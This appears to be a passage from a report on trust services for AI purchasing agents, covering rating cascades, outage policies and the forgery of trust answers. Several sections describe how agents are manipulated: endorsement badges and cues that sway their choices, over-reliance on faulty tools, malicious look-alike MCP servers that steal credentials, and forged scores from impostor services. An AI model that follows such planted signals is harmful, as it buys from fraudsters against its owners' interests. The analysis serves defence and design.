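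The model may also overstate the harm to buyers because it assumes that one person's gain from matching others is another's loss. If many orders keep a supplier in business, everyone benefits from some agreement. But buyers competing for scarce capacity have a reason to differ. Morris and Shin found that people who want to avoid one another put extra weight on their private information, which would relieve the crowding, but an agent with a fixed rule to buy at 90 or above cannot make that adjustment.

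### The AIG downgrade

In finance, contracts often make many parties act on a rating at the same time. The insurer American International Group (AIG) had sold credit default swaps, which work like insurance on bonds, to cover securities linked to home loans. If those securities lost value, AIG often had to hand over collateral, but only for losses above a threshold. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) explains that this threshold often depended on AIG's own credit rating. For Goldman Sachs, which held $17 billion of these contracts, the threshold was 4% as long as AIG's rating stayed in the AA range.

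On Monday, 15 September 2008, all three main rating agencies downgraded AIG below that range. The collateral its customers demanded rose from $23.4 billion on the previous Friday to $32.0 billion, and the unpaid part rose from $4.5 billion to $12.4 billion. The next day, according to ProPublica's *AIG's Downward Spiral*, the Federal Reserve pledged $85 billion to save the company.

AIG was already unhealthy before the downgrade. It eventually lost more than $30 billion on the swaps and at least $21 billion from lending out securities and investing the cash it received for them. Borrowers had begun to return those securities before the downgrade, and they took back $5.2 billion in cash that Monday alone. Lehman Brothers also went bankrupt that day, so falling prices may explain part of the new demands. But the downgrade left AIG almost no time to raise money. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's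 *September 2008* reports that an analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had already listed the rating triggers among AIG's main risks in August.

When purchasing agents share the same threshold, a small drop in a supplier's score can make them all stop buying at once. If 10,000 agents required a score of at least 90 and a valve supplier's score fell from 90 to 89, all of them would stop buying from it, although the supplier had hardly changed. If their thresholds were spread evenly between 80 and 100, the same drop would stop only about 500.

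### Ratings that come true

A rating can also cause the failure it predicts. *Feedback effects of credit ratings* (Manso, 2013) models a company whose interest payments rise when its rating falls. The company's owners decide when to stop paying its debts, and the rating agency tries only to predict defaults accurately.

The same company can then have two accurate ratings. A lenient agency's high rating keeps interest low, so the company is likely to survive, as the rating predicted. A strict agency's low rating raises interest and makes default more likely, so that rating is accurate too. Both agencies would pass a test of accuracy alone, but in the main numerical example of Manso's 2011 version, the expected cost of bankruptcy is about 10% of the company's assets under the strict agency and close to zero under the lenient one.

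There is some evidence that a label can affect prices without any new information. Manso cites a study of a 2005 change in the rules for Lehman Brothers' bond indices, which moved some bonds from "high yield" to "investment grade". Their prices rose unusually fast, although the change revealed nothing about the companies that issued them.

Requiring several raters to agree can also do harm. In the model, if the interest a company pays depends on its lowest rating, only the outcome with the most defaults survives. A purchasing agent that requires approval from every rater also follows the lowest rating. If many agents did this, one strict rater could cut off a supplier's income, and the supplier might then do less of the testing and maintenance that had kept its valves safe.

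Manso suggests having rated companies pay agencies a small fee, which would give the agencies a reason to want the companies to survive. That brings back the conflict of interest behind the inflated mortgage ratings, although Manso argues that the distortion would be small if the agency valued its reputation much more than the fee.

Acting on the same rating can also help people coordinate. *Credit ratings and investments*, by Bayona, Peia and Vlahu, reports a laboratory experiment that compared markets with and without a rating agency. Ratings worked mainly by changing what investors expected other investors to do. The paper concludes that the good effects probably outweigh the bad, because even inflated ratings helped investors coordinate on funding companies.

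### How shopping agents respond to endorsements

These models matter for AI agents only if agents follow ratings closely and in similar ways. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and asked three AI models to choose among eight products. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges, so differences in quality could not explain the results. The table shows how such changes would affect a product that the AI model otherwise chose 10% of the time.

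| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Depending on the model, a product with the badge could cost 65% to 138% more and remain as attractive. The badge still had a large effect when the models received a plain list of data instead of a web page. In some product categories, the models never chose certain brands.

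People also respond to ratings and badges, but apparently less strongly than agents do. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials. Higher ratings changed people's choices by 5 percentage points and persuasive messages changed them by 9.9, while some effects on agents exceeded 90 points.

Near-universal agreement can depend on a very weak preference, which a small price difference would overcome. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave models pairs of closely matched products and added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Six types of sentence each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. This study and the one by Allouah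 and colleagues mostly used older models, so the exact figures may not hold for current agents.

Agents also give up good information of their own. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) found that they often adopted a tool's wrong answer even when they had answered correctly without the tool. Some questioned the answer in their reasoning but still passed it on without a warning. Asking them to verify the tool's output helped, but a similar instruction had no measurable effect in Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues' forged-database tests.

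Different agents may not all make the same choice. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models differed considerably in how they weighed sellers' ratings, reviews and prices. The newsletter Latent Space asked leading models for product recommendations in 161 categories, and they all shared one dominant first choice in 28 of them. A shared trust service could reduce this variety, especially if developers gave every agent the same rating threshold.

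Users and registries can restore some variety in agents' choices. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to prioritize price, the "Overall Pick" badge lost much of its influence, but telling them to ignore a product's position did little. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on listings of software tools. When the listings were identical, the models picked the first tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second. Listing tools in random order would spread agents across equally good ones with almost no drawback.

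### A test with limited supply

These experiments tested agents one at a time, so they cannot show what happens when thousands compete for the same supplier. Researchers could test this in simulated markets with several hundred suppliers of known quality, each able to fill a limited number of orders. They would randomly assign each market one of three arrangements: a single accurate rating that all agents share, a separate and less accurate rating for each agent, or a shared average of those separate ratings. In some markets they would also falsely mark a good supplier as unsafe, and in others they would lower a good supplier's score by one point.

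The researchers would mainly measure the average value that buyers received, counting an unfilled order as zero. They would also record how many good suppliers got no orders, how many failed after a small downgrade, and how long a wrongly marked supplier took to recover. If buyers did worse with the single accurate rating than with the less accurate separate ones, the harm would come from sharing the rating. Repeating the test with larger suppliers and more varied thresholds would show whether spare capacity or less uniform rules could prevent that harm.

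## Should an agent proceed when the service does not answer?

Agents that share a trust service all lose it at once. If a purchasing agent asks for a supplier's score and gets no reply, it can fail open (place the order anyway) or fail closed (stop).

Suppose a good deal brings $20, a bad one loses $1,000, and 1% of deals are bad. Proceeding without an answer then gains $19.80 and loses $10 per deal on average, so it pays. But if attackers can cause outages, more of the deals offered during one may be bad. If 5% are bad, proceeding gains $19 and loses $50, so stopping is better.

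If *G* is the gain from a good deal and *L* the loss from a bad one, proceeding pays only when the share of bad deals is below:

*G* / (*G* + *L*)

Here that is 20/1,020, or about 2%. Fraudsters could reach it by making twice as many attempts as usual during an outage.

The agent rarely knows why the service isn't answering. With these figures, proceeding earns $9.80 a deal if the outage is innocent and loses $31 if it is hostile. Proceeding therefore pays on average only if the chance that the outage is hostile is below 9.80/40.80, or 24%.

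Waiting is often better than either proceeding or giving up. If the service will catch every bad deal once it returns, a deal that is certain to remain available is worth $19.80 to an agent that waits. Even in an innocent outage, waiting is better than proceeding if the deal has more than about a 50% chance of still being available after the delay. Most orders for valves can wait an hour, but a purchase at a rapidly changing price may not be able to.

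The agents' rule also affects what attackers do. If agents always proceed, a fraudster gains by blocking the service's answers. If agents always stop, a competitor or an extortionist can use the same attack to halt trade.

### Why browsers gave up asking

Web browsers faced this choice for years when they checked whether a certificate authority had revoked a website's certificate. Many used the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the browser asks the authority about each certificate it encounters. If no answer came, the browser usually connected anyway, a policy called soft-fail.

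Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, gave practical reasons for this in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on the blog ImperialViolet. Some public wifi networks block all traffic until the user signs in on an encrypted page. The block covers the authority's servers too, so a browser that required an answer could never open the sign-in page. For such a browser, an authority's outage would also make every website that uses its certificates unreachable.

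But Langley argued that soft-fail defeats the purpose of the check. An attacker usually has to intercept the victim's traffic to misuse a stolen certificate, and can then block the check as well. Langley compared the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The check was also slow, taking a median of about 300 milliseconds, and it told the authority which sites people visited. *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), written after a serious security bug forced many websites to replace their certificates, repeated that switching the checks on made users no safer.

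GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* objects that not every attacker can easily block a check. The objection partly applies to agents, because a dishonest valve supplier does not normally control the network between a purchasing agent and its trust service. A check that fails open would therefore still stop the supplier on most days. But the supplier can wait for an outage, or pay someone to cause one by flooding the service with traffic. It could then sell to thousands of agents at once.

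Engineers also tried attaching the answer to the certificate. With OCSP stapling, the website fetches a recent signed answer from the authority and sends it to each visitor, so the visitor no longer needs to reach the authority. An agent registered with ANS can similarly supply a receipt from the log. *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services* (Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal, 2020) found that 28.5% of the encrypted sites it studied used stapling.

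A thief can leave the answer out, and a browser that fails open will connect anyway. An option called Must Staple closed this gap by marking a certificate as invalid unless the answer was attached. Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* reports that only a very small percentage of its subscribers requested the option. Few websites may be willing to risk going offline for a stricter check, but patchy support in browsers and server software also discouraged them.

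Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. At its peak earlier that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month, or more than 140,000 a second. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because even a certificate authority that keeps no records could be legally ordered to collect them. The service also used considerable resources every year.

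### Lists delivered in advance

A browser can avoid choosing between failing open and failing closed if it already has the revocation data it needs. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes how Firefox downloads a compressed record of every revoked certificate that appears in the transparency logs, updates it every 12 hours, and checks each website's certificate against this local copy. The check sends no network request, so an outage at a certificate authority cannot interrupt it.

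Compression made this practical by reducing the download to an average of 300 kB a day for CRLite, compared with about 300 MB for the authorities' own lists. Chrome's hand-picked list is about 600 kB and covers only 1% of the four million revocations. Firefox includes all of them because about half come without a stated reason, and some of those probably involve security problems that the owner chose not to disclose. CRLite also cut the median time to set up an encrypted connection from 56 to 40 milliseconds as its share of checks rose from zero to 80%. Mozilla's *Firefox Security Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025) reports that CRLite has since reached Android phones.

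Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* explains that a revocation list that a user downloaded earlier on a trusted network still works on a hostile one. An attacker can block updates to the list, but must keep blocking them from the moment of revocation instead of only during the attack.

A trust service could deliver its ratings in the same way. If each agent's shortened identifier, score and date took 20 bytes in total, a list of the roughly 940,000 registrations that ASPERN counted would be about 19 MB. A company's server could easily download that every day, and the trust service would then not learn who was considering buying from whom.

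A list of bad suppliers would not be enough on its own. A certificate's absence from a revocation list is a good sign because an authority has already approved the certificate. But a supplier that registered this morning may be absent from a list of bad suppliers only because nobody has examined it. An agent should treat any supplier without a score as unrated rather than safe.

Agents that rely on lists also learn late when an approval is withdrawn. Suppose thieves again take over the domain of a valve supplier that receives one $500 order a day from each of 10,000 agents. The trust service withdraws its approval at once, but the agents update their lists only every 12 hours, at different times. An agent takes six hours on average to learn of the withdrawal, and in that time the thieves collect about 2,500 orders worth $1.25 million. A live check would prevent nearly all of these orders,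 so it is still worth making for large orders, with the list used if the service does not answer.

### Apple's outage of November 2020

Apple had moved in the opposite direction, from a stored list to live checks. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020) explains that when a user opened an app, the Mac checked with Apple's servers whether the developer's certificate was still valid. On 12 November 2020, those servers failed for several hours, and many people could not open the apps they used every day.

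Apple designed Macs to open apps without checking them when there was no internet connection. But as the blog Daring Fireball (2020) pointed out, the software apparently could not handle a server that was reachable but did not respond. *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020) quotes the developer Jeff Johnson, who found that blocking the Mac's connection to the server fixed the problem.

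The design had the drawbacks of both policies. It failed open for anyone who could block the connection, including an attacker, and failed closed when Apple made an innocent mistake. An agent can avoid the second problem by setting a deadline. For example, if the trust service has not replied within two seconds, the agent can treat it as unresponsive and apply its rule for that case.

Apple kept the check. The digital rights group EFF explained that it lets Apple stop malicious software when a developer is dishonest or a thief has stolen the developer's keys. The older list had reached Macs only every couple of weeks, while the live check could block an app within minutes. But the live check also spread mistakes just as quickly, such as an accidental revocation that stopped some old HP printer software from working.

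After the outage, Apple promised "strong protections against server failure" and a way for users to opt out. *Safely open apps on your Mac* now describes Apple's check for known malware as resilient to server failures. Users can override a warning for a particular app, but the guidance mentions no general opt-out.

### Dyn and AWS: no answer and an empty answer

The 2016 attack on Dyn caused the simplest kind of outage. Dyn ran DNS servers for many companies, and attackers used Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, to flood those servers with traffic. Popular sites including Twitter and Netflix were inaccessible for a few hours because browsers could not look up their addresses. Kashaf and colleagues estimate that the attack affected 178,000 domains and tens of millions of users. Some of the affected companies had never hired Dyn, including Pinterest, which used the delivery network Fastly,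 which in turn used Dyn.

In October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a DNS failure with no attacker. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that updates the address records of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services need. One program writes plans for these records, and three copies of a second program apply them from separate locations. It went wrong in four steps:

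1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, but then ran unusually slowly.
2. A second copy applied a much newer plan.
3. The slow copy, relying on its outdated check, overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second copy deleted old plans to tidy up, including the one now in use. This left the database's address record empty.

None of the three copies could repair the record, so engineers had to do it by hand. The copies ran independently, but the redundancy did not help because they all changed the same record. The database was unreachable for almost three hours, but knock-on failures continued after that. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) puts the whole disruption at more than 15 hours and lists Slack and Snapchat among the services affected.

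A rule for when the service does not answer is not enough, because the service may answer with invalid data. AWS had designed its support site to bypass its account-checking system if that system failed to respond. During the outage, the system instead returned invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

The automatic health checks on AWS's servers also failed some healthy servers, and AWS's software took that working capacity out of service until engineers disabled the automatic removal. AWS plans to limit how much capacity one failed round of checks can remove. A trust service could likewise require human approval before it downgraded more than, say, 1% of suppliers in an hour. Such a rule would probably have stopped Google's 2009 mistake, which marked nearly every website as harmful.

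### Cloudflare: a score that was not a score

Cloudflare's failure of 18 November 2025 affected different parts of the company in different ways. Its bot-scoring software had room for 200 traits of a visitor and normally used about 60. The faulty file exceeded the limit. Cloudflare reports these effects:

| Part of Cloudflare | Response to the fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Newer traffic servers | Crashed | Visitors saw error pages |
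| Older traffic servers | Gave every visitor a bot score of zero | Sites with rules against bots blocked real people |
| Login service | Rejected new logins but kept existing sessions | People already logged in could continue |
| Email security | Continued without one source of reputation data | Spam detection became less accurate, with no critical impact |

Cloudflare does not say how many real people these sites turned away. The score of zero was more misleading than a crash because websites could not tell it from a real result. The older servers could have reported that no score was available, which would have let each website apply its own rule. The servers could also have kept using the last working file, which is how engineers eventually fixed the problem.

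ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, notes that the outage also affected OpenAI and Anthropic. A purchasing agent might therefore have lost its AI model at the same time as a trust service hosted on Cloudflare, which would at least have stopped it from buying without a trust check.

### Dependence on a few providers

Two trust services cannot back each other up if they need the same provider. Kashaf and colleagues found that 89% of the 100,000 most popular websites depended on an outside company for DNS, content delivery or certificate checks and had no substitute if that company failed.

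The Dyn attack did little to change this. Between 2016 and 2020, the share of sites critically dependent on an outside DNS provider rose by 4.7 percentage points, and the share affected by the three largest providers rose from 29% to 40%. The 100 most popular sites became slightly less dependent, perhaps because they could afford a second provider. Some sites also depended on a DNS provider indirectly. DNSMadeEasy directly served about 1% of the sites, but its failure could have affected 25% because the certificate authority DigiCert also relied on it.

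A more recent study suggests that dependence on outside providers is still widespread, though it measured something different. *Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) looked up the addresses of a million popular domains from a list dated February 2026 and found that more than half of the websites used delivery networks that also offer bot detection, such as Cloudflare and Akamai. This does not show how many of the sites have a backup.

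Government services face similar risks. *Assessing Resilience in Authoritative DNS Infrastructure Supporting Government Services* (Septiadi, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) examined 7,307 such services in six countries. Australia and the United Kingdom relied heavily on foreign cloud companies for DNS, and US services often had too little redundancy between networks.

An agent needs a rule for when a service does not answer, even when there is no major outage, because more than half of the servers in one study did not answer on an ordinary day. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to contact 179 servers that provide tools to agents, taken from two registries. Only 76 accepted a connection within five seconds, and 65 of those were on Cloudflare's network. The sample exaggerates the concentration, because 56 of the 76 came from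 Smithery, a registry that hosts its listed servers itself. If all 56 were on Cloudflare, only 9 of the other 20 were. Another limitation is that the measurements date from June 2025.

An agent may also get no useful answer because the provider mistakes it for an unwanted bot. Gundelach and colleagues visited 10,000 websites with four browser set-ups. Sites blocked an automated browser with no visible window 15% of the time, compared with 7% for the others. A trust service that uses a commercial bot filter should make sure the filter does not block the agents that rely on the service.

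Physical attacks can disable backups in the same region. *Sovereign 2.0* (2026) describes drone strikes that year that damaged AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. In the Emirates, the strikes significantly impaired two of AWS's availability zones, which are groups of data centres that are supposed to fail separately. Many customers had planned only for the loss of one zone.

### How long an old answer remains useful

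If an agent has bought from a supplier before, it may have a stored approval to use when the trust service does not answer. Similarly, the DNS standard RFC 8767 lets a resolver keep using an expired address for a limited time if it cannot get a new one. That would have helped in the Dyn attack, when resolvers got no reply, but it would not have solved the AWS problem, because the DNS servers did reply and a resolver would have accepted the empty record as current.

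How old an approval can safely be depends on the stakes. Suppose approvals are correct when issued, 0.1% of approved suppliers turn bad each day, and a good deal still brings $20. The table shows when proceeding on an old approval stops being profitable.

| Loss from a bad deal | Highest share of bad suppliers at which proceeding pays | Maximum age of the approval |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 17% | about 6 months |
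| $1,000 | 2% | 20 days |
| $10,000 | 0.2% | 2 days |
| $100,000 | 0.02% | 5 hours |

These limits would be too long in a hostile outage. If suppliers turned bad ten times as fast, the 20-day limit would fall to two days. A signature on the old approval does not help, because it proves who issued the approval but not that the approval is still current. Raskar and colleagues make the same point about signed DNS records.

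Stored answers can also preserve a mistake. In 2016, the certificate authority GlobalSign accidentally marked valid certificates as revoked, which blocked access to Dropbox, the Guardian and other sites. According to Kashaf and colleagues, the problem lasted for more than a week because computers had stored the wrong answers. An agent that stores a refusal should check it again soon after the service recovers, because repeating the query takes almost no effort and a false refusal can deprive an honest supplier of many orders.

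An expiry date limits both kinds of mistake without anyone sending a correction. Web certificates could last up to 398 days in 2025, and de Wet reports a plan for much shorter ones in *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP*. But shorter approvals leave less time to repair the service that renews them. A website that renews a 45-day certificate after 30 days can survive a 15-day outage, while an agent whose approvals expire after an hour may have to stop trading within an hour of the service failing.

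### When the service comes back

Thousands of waiting agents can overload a service as it recovers and make it fail again. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites Google Cloud's June 2025 outage, which began in the system that checks permission for every request. When its parts restarted, they all contacted the same databases at once and overloaded them, which prolonged the outage for hours. AWS had a similar problem after it repaired DynamoDB. Software that manages its physical servers tried to reconnect to all of them, but there were so many that the attempts timed out and joined the queue again. Engineers had to slow down new work and restart parts of the system. At Cloudflare, a backlog of logins and repeated attempts overwhelmed the customer dashboard after the main fault was over.

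Staggered retries reduce this risk. If 10,000 agents each retry every second, the service gets 10,000 requests a second. If each agent instead retries at a random moment in the next minute, the service gets about 167 a second. Agents can also double their wait after each failure. The service should still limit how many requests it accepts, because some agents may not space out their retries.

### Rules that vary with the stakes

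An agent can combine these methods and choose among them by the size of the order and what it already knows. Before an outage, its owner could give it rules such as these:

- For a small repeat order, use the stored approval if it is recent enough.
- For a small order from a new supplier, proceed only within an exposure limit that covers the whole outage, so that many small purchases cannot add up to a large loss.
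- For a large order, wait and try again at random intervals.
- If a large order cannot wait, ask a person or a second service that does not use the same provider.
- If the answer is incomplete, out of range or suddenly the same for every supplier, treat it as silence.

The last rule would catch a fault like Cloudflare's zero scores, but not a single false score of 93. The rules work best if owners choose different limits. If every agent used the same maximum age for approvals, they might all stop buying at the same moment during a long outage.

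### Measuring fraud during outages

To choose these limits, owners need to know how many bad deals agents encounter when the service does not answer. Agents could record every unanswered query during real outages. Once the service returned, researchers could check those suppliers, follow up the agents' orders, and compare the share of bad deals with the share when the service is working. They should also record how many deals were still available, because that determines how much agents lose by waiting.

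Real outages may be too rare or too mild to show what attackers would do, so the service could also run trials with volunteer agents. In some trials, it would withhold answers at random without telling anyone. In others, testers would cause the silence and offer dummy deals, and the service would pay them for each order they won, minus what they had spent. About 2,300 deals in each group would give an 80% chance of telling a 1% share of bad deals from a 2% share. If the share stayed below *G*/(*G* + *L*) even when the testers caused the silence, agents could safely fail open for orders of that size. Above that level, they should wait or rely on a stored approval.

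## How can an agent know it has reached the real service?

A forged answer can do more harm than no answer, because an agent that receives a forged answer has no reason to apply its rules for an outage. If a fraudster runs a copy of the trust service and returns a score of 93 for a dishonest valve supplier, the purchasing agent will order as usual.

The agent relies on several things when it asks for a score, and a forger can attack each of them:

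| What the agent relies on | What a forger does | What the forger gains |
|---|---|---|
| The configured address | Registers a look-alike name, or buys the real one after it expires | Every query from agents that use that name |
| DNS | Changes the record, or plants a false answer in a resolver | Queries for the real name |
| Network routing | Diverts traffic meant for the real server | Queries from the parts of the internet that follow the false route |
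| The certificate | Obtains one for the service's name | A server that passes for the real one, once traffic reaches it |
| The signature on the answer | Steals or misuses the signing key | False answers that pass from any server |

To impersonate a service, an attacker usually has to both divert its traffic and obtain a false certificate, because diverted traffic otherwise reaches a server without the right certificate, and a false certificate is useless until traffic arrives. But these two steps are not independent, because certificate authorities use DNS and the network to decide who may have a certificate. In Google's example, the applicant has to place a random value on the domain, which anyone who controls the domain's DNS records for even an hour can do.

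### Wrong and expired addresses

An attacker who uses a look-alike name owns that name, and can get a genuine certificate for it without a second attack. The Hacker News (2025) reported on "postmark-mcp", a package that used the name of the email company Postmark, with which it had no connection, and secretly copied the emails that agents sent through it. OECD's *Malicious AI Agent Supply Chain Attack Exploits MCP Server Lookalikes* (2026) describes a larger campaign, which researchers observed over four months. Attackers used look-alike MCP servers and altered copies of real ones to steal credentials.

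An impostor package can pass for the real one if its name is only slightly different. The official MCP server for GitHub has a name that begins with its publisher's prefix, "@modelcontextprotocol". Someone registered a similar name without that prefix, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws. The impostor sent details of each computer that installed it to an outside address. OSV's *MAL-2026-5476* (2026) describes the same trick with a tool for fetching web pages. The outside address contained the word "canary", so both packages may have been demonstrations.

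Registries differ in how well they keep impostors out. UpGuard found 3 to 15 look-alikes per brand on MCP.so, an unmoderated registry of more than 16,500 servers. GitHub's registry lists about 57 servers, all official. CYFIRMA's *EXPLOITATION OF MODEL CONTEXT PROTOCOL IN AGENTIC AI DEPLOYMENTS* reports that nine of eleven public registries accepted a malicious test server without review. Both UpGuard and CYFIRMA sell security services, so they have a commercial interest in the threat appearing serious.

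An agent that searched such a registry for a trust service would need another trust service to check the result. Its owner should therefore choose the service and confirm its address through some other channel.

An address that was correct when someone chose it can also later come under someone else's control. WHOIS is a public service for looking up who owns a domain. The registry for .mobi moved its WHOIS server to a new name, and the old name expired in December 2023. In *We Spent $20 To Achieve RCE* (2024), watchTowr Labs describes buying the old name and setting up its own WHOIS server there. In less than a week, the server received 2.5 million queries from more than 135,000 systems, including government mail servers and security companies.

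Some certificate authorities were also querying this WHOIS server. They verified applicants by emailing the contact address listed in WHOIS, so whoever ran the server could choose where the email went. When the researchers applied to GlobalSign for a certificate for microsoft.mobi, its system offered to send the verification email to them. They stopped there, without obtaining a certificate. In an incident report hosted by Mozilla (2024), GlobalSign confirmed the mistake and said it had found other discrepancies in its list of WHOIS servers.

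This happened because WHOIS has no standard way to find the right server, so programmers write server addresses into their software and rarely check them again. Domain Incite notes that even Name.com, which belongs to the company that runs .mobi, was still querying the old server.

Trust services for agents are young, and many will close. Some agents may still be running the sample code from AgentKarma, which has shut down its database. If AgentKarma's domain lapsed, a fraudster could buy it and answer those agents' requests. An operator that closes should keep its old domain names registered for years, and agents should stop using an address that nobody has confirmed recently.

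### DigiNotar

The best-documented impersonation began with an intrusion at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that browsers worldwide trusted. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports the security company Fox-IT's investigation. The intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The intruder compromised all eight servers that managed DigiNotar's certificate authorities.

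Investigators identified 531 false certificates, including some for Google, Skype, Facebook and the CIA. There may have been more, because the intruder controlled the servers where DigiNotar kept its logs.

One certificate covered every Google subdomain, and from 4 August attackers used it to impersonate Google. They probably diverted traffic by planting false answers in DNS resolvers. About 298,140 internet addresses reached the false sites, 95% of them in Iran. This is only a rough measure of how many people were affected, because several people can share an address. The attackers could have read victims' email and stolen their passwords.

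Checking the certificate with DigiNotar did not help. Its status service returned "good" 654,313 times, because such services usually returned "good" for any certificate the authority had not revoked, even one it had no record of issuing. Even a browser that refused to connect without an answer would have accepted the certificate. On Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar later changed the service to reject every certificate missing from its records. A trust service should likewise reject any supplier missing from its records.

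DigiNotar had discovered the intrusion on 19 July, after it repaired a broken daily test that compared issued certificates with office records. Staff revoked the false certificates they found and believed they had contained the problem, but they had missed the Google one. *Operation Black Tulip*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises the company for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities.

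The public found out on 28 August, when a Gmail user in Iran posted on a support forum that Chrome had shown a warning and blocked the connection to Google. Chrome used pinning for Google's own sites, which means it stored in advance which keys or authorities to expect for those sites and rejected all others. Without pinning, the attack could have lasted much longer. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August, 50 days after the intruder had created it, and browsers soon removed DigiNotar from their root stores.

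### One careless authority is enough

A quorum rule makes false approvals rarer, but adding authorities to a root store makes them more likely, because a browser accepts a certificate from any authority on its list. If a root store holds 100 authorities, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious failure in a given year, the chance that at least one fails that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

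A certificate authority can cause this kind of failure without an intruder. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian authority, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS resolver, without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said it had created them for internal tests and that someone had entered the wrong address.

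Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. An impersonator would have needed a private key, which Fina says it destroyed, and a way to intercept traffic to 1.1.1.1. The victim's device would also have had to trust Fina. Microsoft's root store included Fina, but those of Apple, Android, Mozilla and Chrome did not.

A false resolver could send an agent to the wrong address for any service, including its trust service. It needs no certificate to forge answers to unencrypted queries, which make up around 60% of the queries that reach Cloudflare's resolver. The agent would still be safe if it checked the trust service's own certificate.

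### The failures of autumn 2026

In September 2026, attackers bypassed certificate authorities' checks by taking over the registries for their targets' top-level domains. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) reports that the attackers compromised the registries for .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa), changed DNS records, and obtained certificates for domains belonging to Google and others. Google has no reason to think the certificate authorities did anything wrong. They checked who controlled each domain, and the attackers had control at the time.

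The news site iTnews counted 32 unauthorized certificates issued from 22 to 27 September, according to CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates*, but nobody has yet reproduced that count. In each hijack, most of the certificates appeared within about 90 minutes. Fadda (2026), in *Certificati veri per domini falsi*, puts the number for Google and YouTube domains at 12.

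A trust service under one of those three domains would have had little protection. The attackers could also have passed the domain test for ANS, which works the same way, and published matching DNS records.

A failure a month later matters more for agents than for people with browsers. An authority normally signs certificates with intermediate keys, which its root key has approved. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) explains that the authority eMudhra had generated eight of these keys incorrectly, so anyone could work out the private keys from the public certificates. Since April 2025, an attacker could have used those private keys to impersonate any website or service.

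Users of Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Safari were safe because those browsers reject certificates that are missing from the transparency logs, and the logs held no entries for these keys in that period. Many other programs do not check the logs. Several of them that developers commonly use to build agents, including Python, Node.js, Go and curl, needed updates before they stopped trusting the keys. Nobody knows whether attackers exploited the flaw against such programs.

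A developer who wants an agent to make the same check as Chrome has to maintain a list of approved logs or find someone who does. Google tells app developers to stop using outside software that enforces transparency with Chrome's own list, because updates to that list have badly broken apps that depended on it.

### Preventing a forgery and exposing one

The DigiNotar intrusion motivated the creation of transparency logs for certificates. An authority submits each certificate to logs run by independent organisations and gets back signed receipts. Many browsers now require receipts from at least two logs, so a single failed or dishonest log is not enough to get a certificate accepted. This prevents attackers from using an unlogged certificate against those browsers. They can still use a logged one, as the registry hijackers did, but the domain's owner can find it in the logs.

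Checks from several network locations help protect against false routes. A forger who diverts traffic near a certificate authority can make the authority's test reach the wrong server. If the authority repeats the test from other countries and internet providers, the forger has to divert traffic for those too. If a false route had a 30% chance of fooling each of five independent locations, it would fool all five only about 0.2% of the time. Google attributes about $2 million in direct losses to such attacks, and reports that the repeated tests worked against real diversions that researchers staged. Repeated tests would not have stopped the hijackers of .gh, because every location would have received the same false DNS records.

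DNSSEC prevents forgers from planting false answers in a resolver if the domain's owner signs its records and the resolver checks them. Each level of DNS authenticates the keys of the level below. Seethiraju and colleagues point out that DNS-AID requires DNSSEC. DNS-AID also publishes a fingerprint of each agent's certificate in the signed records, so an agent can reject a certificate from the wrong authority. But whoever controls the registry above a domain can probably replace the domain's keys and the fingerprint together.

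The order in which an agent adds checks therefore matters. ANS adds the DNS fingerprint first and the log entry last. Zhang and colleagues propose the reverse, with the log at their middle level and DNSSEC at the top. Their order is better against a hijacked registry because the DNS fingerprint would match the forger's certificate, whereas requiring a log entry would at least force the forger to leave a public trace.

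The table shows whether each defence would stop a forger from deceiving an agent that already has the right address:

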